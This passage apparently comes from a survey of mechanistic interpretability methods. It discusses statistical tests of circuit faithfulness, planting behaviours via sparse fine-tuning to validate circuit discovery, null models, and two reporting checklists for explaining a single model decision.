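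Some disagreement between the measures is harmless, because a tiny change in probability flips the result when two answers are almost tied. The test on new prompts also replaces the signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly check the mechanism either. For a single decision, it is therefore worth checking that the circuit gives the model's actual answer and trying more than one kind of replacement.

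*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants a behaviour in an existing language model by adding a set of trainable features. Examples of the behaviour update only a designated part of the set, while all other examples update the whole set. Any circuit for the behaviour should then lie in the designated part, which the researchers test by removing that part. This method avoids the tiny models used in InterpBench, but it identifies only the region that contains the circuit, not the circuit's exact parts.

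### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests.

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. The tests allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model did.
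- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that someone has just added to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
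| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Sentences about Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Comparing years | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one. The failures are therefore more informative. The circuits that failed still have some value, since those in the last two rows were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for Mary and John, and about half from the one for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

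Removing a circuit and watching the model fail turned out to be a poor test by itself. For the same two circuits, replacing the signals on every connection in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. *MechRL* (2026) uses removal but also checks whether a circuit contains the components that people had already identified and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse.

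The comparison with random circuits is the easiest to adapt to a single decision, because it needs only one prompt. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the candidate was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. At their 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100. Passing would show that the choice of connections matters for this prompt, though another circuit might do equally well.

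### What to report

Joshi et al. and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* each list what researchers should report. The lists overlap but guard against different mistakes.

| | Joshi and colleagues | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Name the quantity measured | Define the behaviour, the inputs, the questions to answer and the kinds of explanation allowed |
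| Strength of the claim | Compare the claim's level on Pearl's hierarchy with the method's, and revise if the claim is higher | State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic |
| Fit | No entry | Report how much error remains |
| Rival explanations | List those not ruled out | Report the whole set that the evidence allows |
| Stability | State what the tests varied | Quantify the uncertainty |
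| Null model | No entry | Compare with at least one |
| Scope | State where the claim stops applying | State the assumptions and the open alternatives |

Suppose an analyst saw the clusters and wrote that the model refused Ana because of her postcode. Joshi and colleagues' list would catch this error, since the claim is causal and the method is not. It could miss a patching result that looks just as good on a network with random weights, because there the claim and the method are on the same level. The other list would catch that result, but it is less strict about wording, because researchers have to name the type of claim without having to compare it with their method.

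Joshi and colleagues' list confusingly classes activation patching as evidence about interventions and interchange interventions as evidence about counterfactuals, although an interchange intervention is a kind of activation patching, as Mueller and colleagues note. Copying Ben's postcode points into Ana's run, for example, is both. The level of evidence should depend on whether the researcher asks about an average or about this one run, whatever the experiment is called.

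*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests null models that take a single run or less, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer or resetting the weights of one block. These take little compute for a probe, but exact patching requires repeating the whole search for each null model, which is another 773,000 runs for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Neither list has an entry for the contrast case, which an explanation of one decision needs, although it could go under the target.
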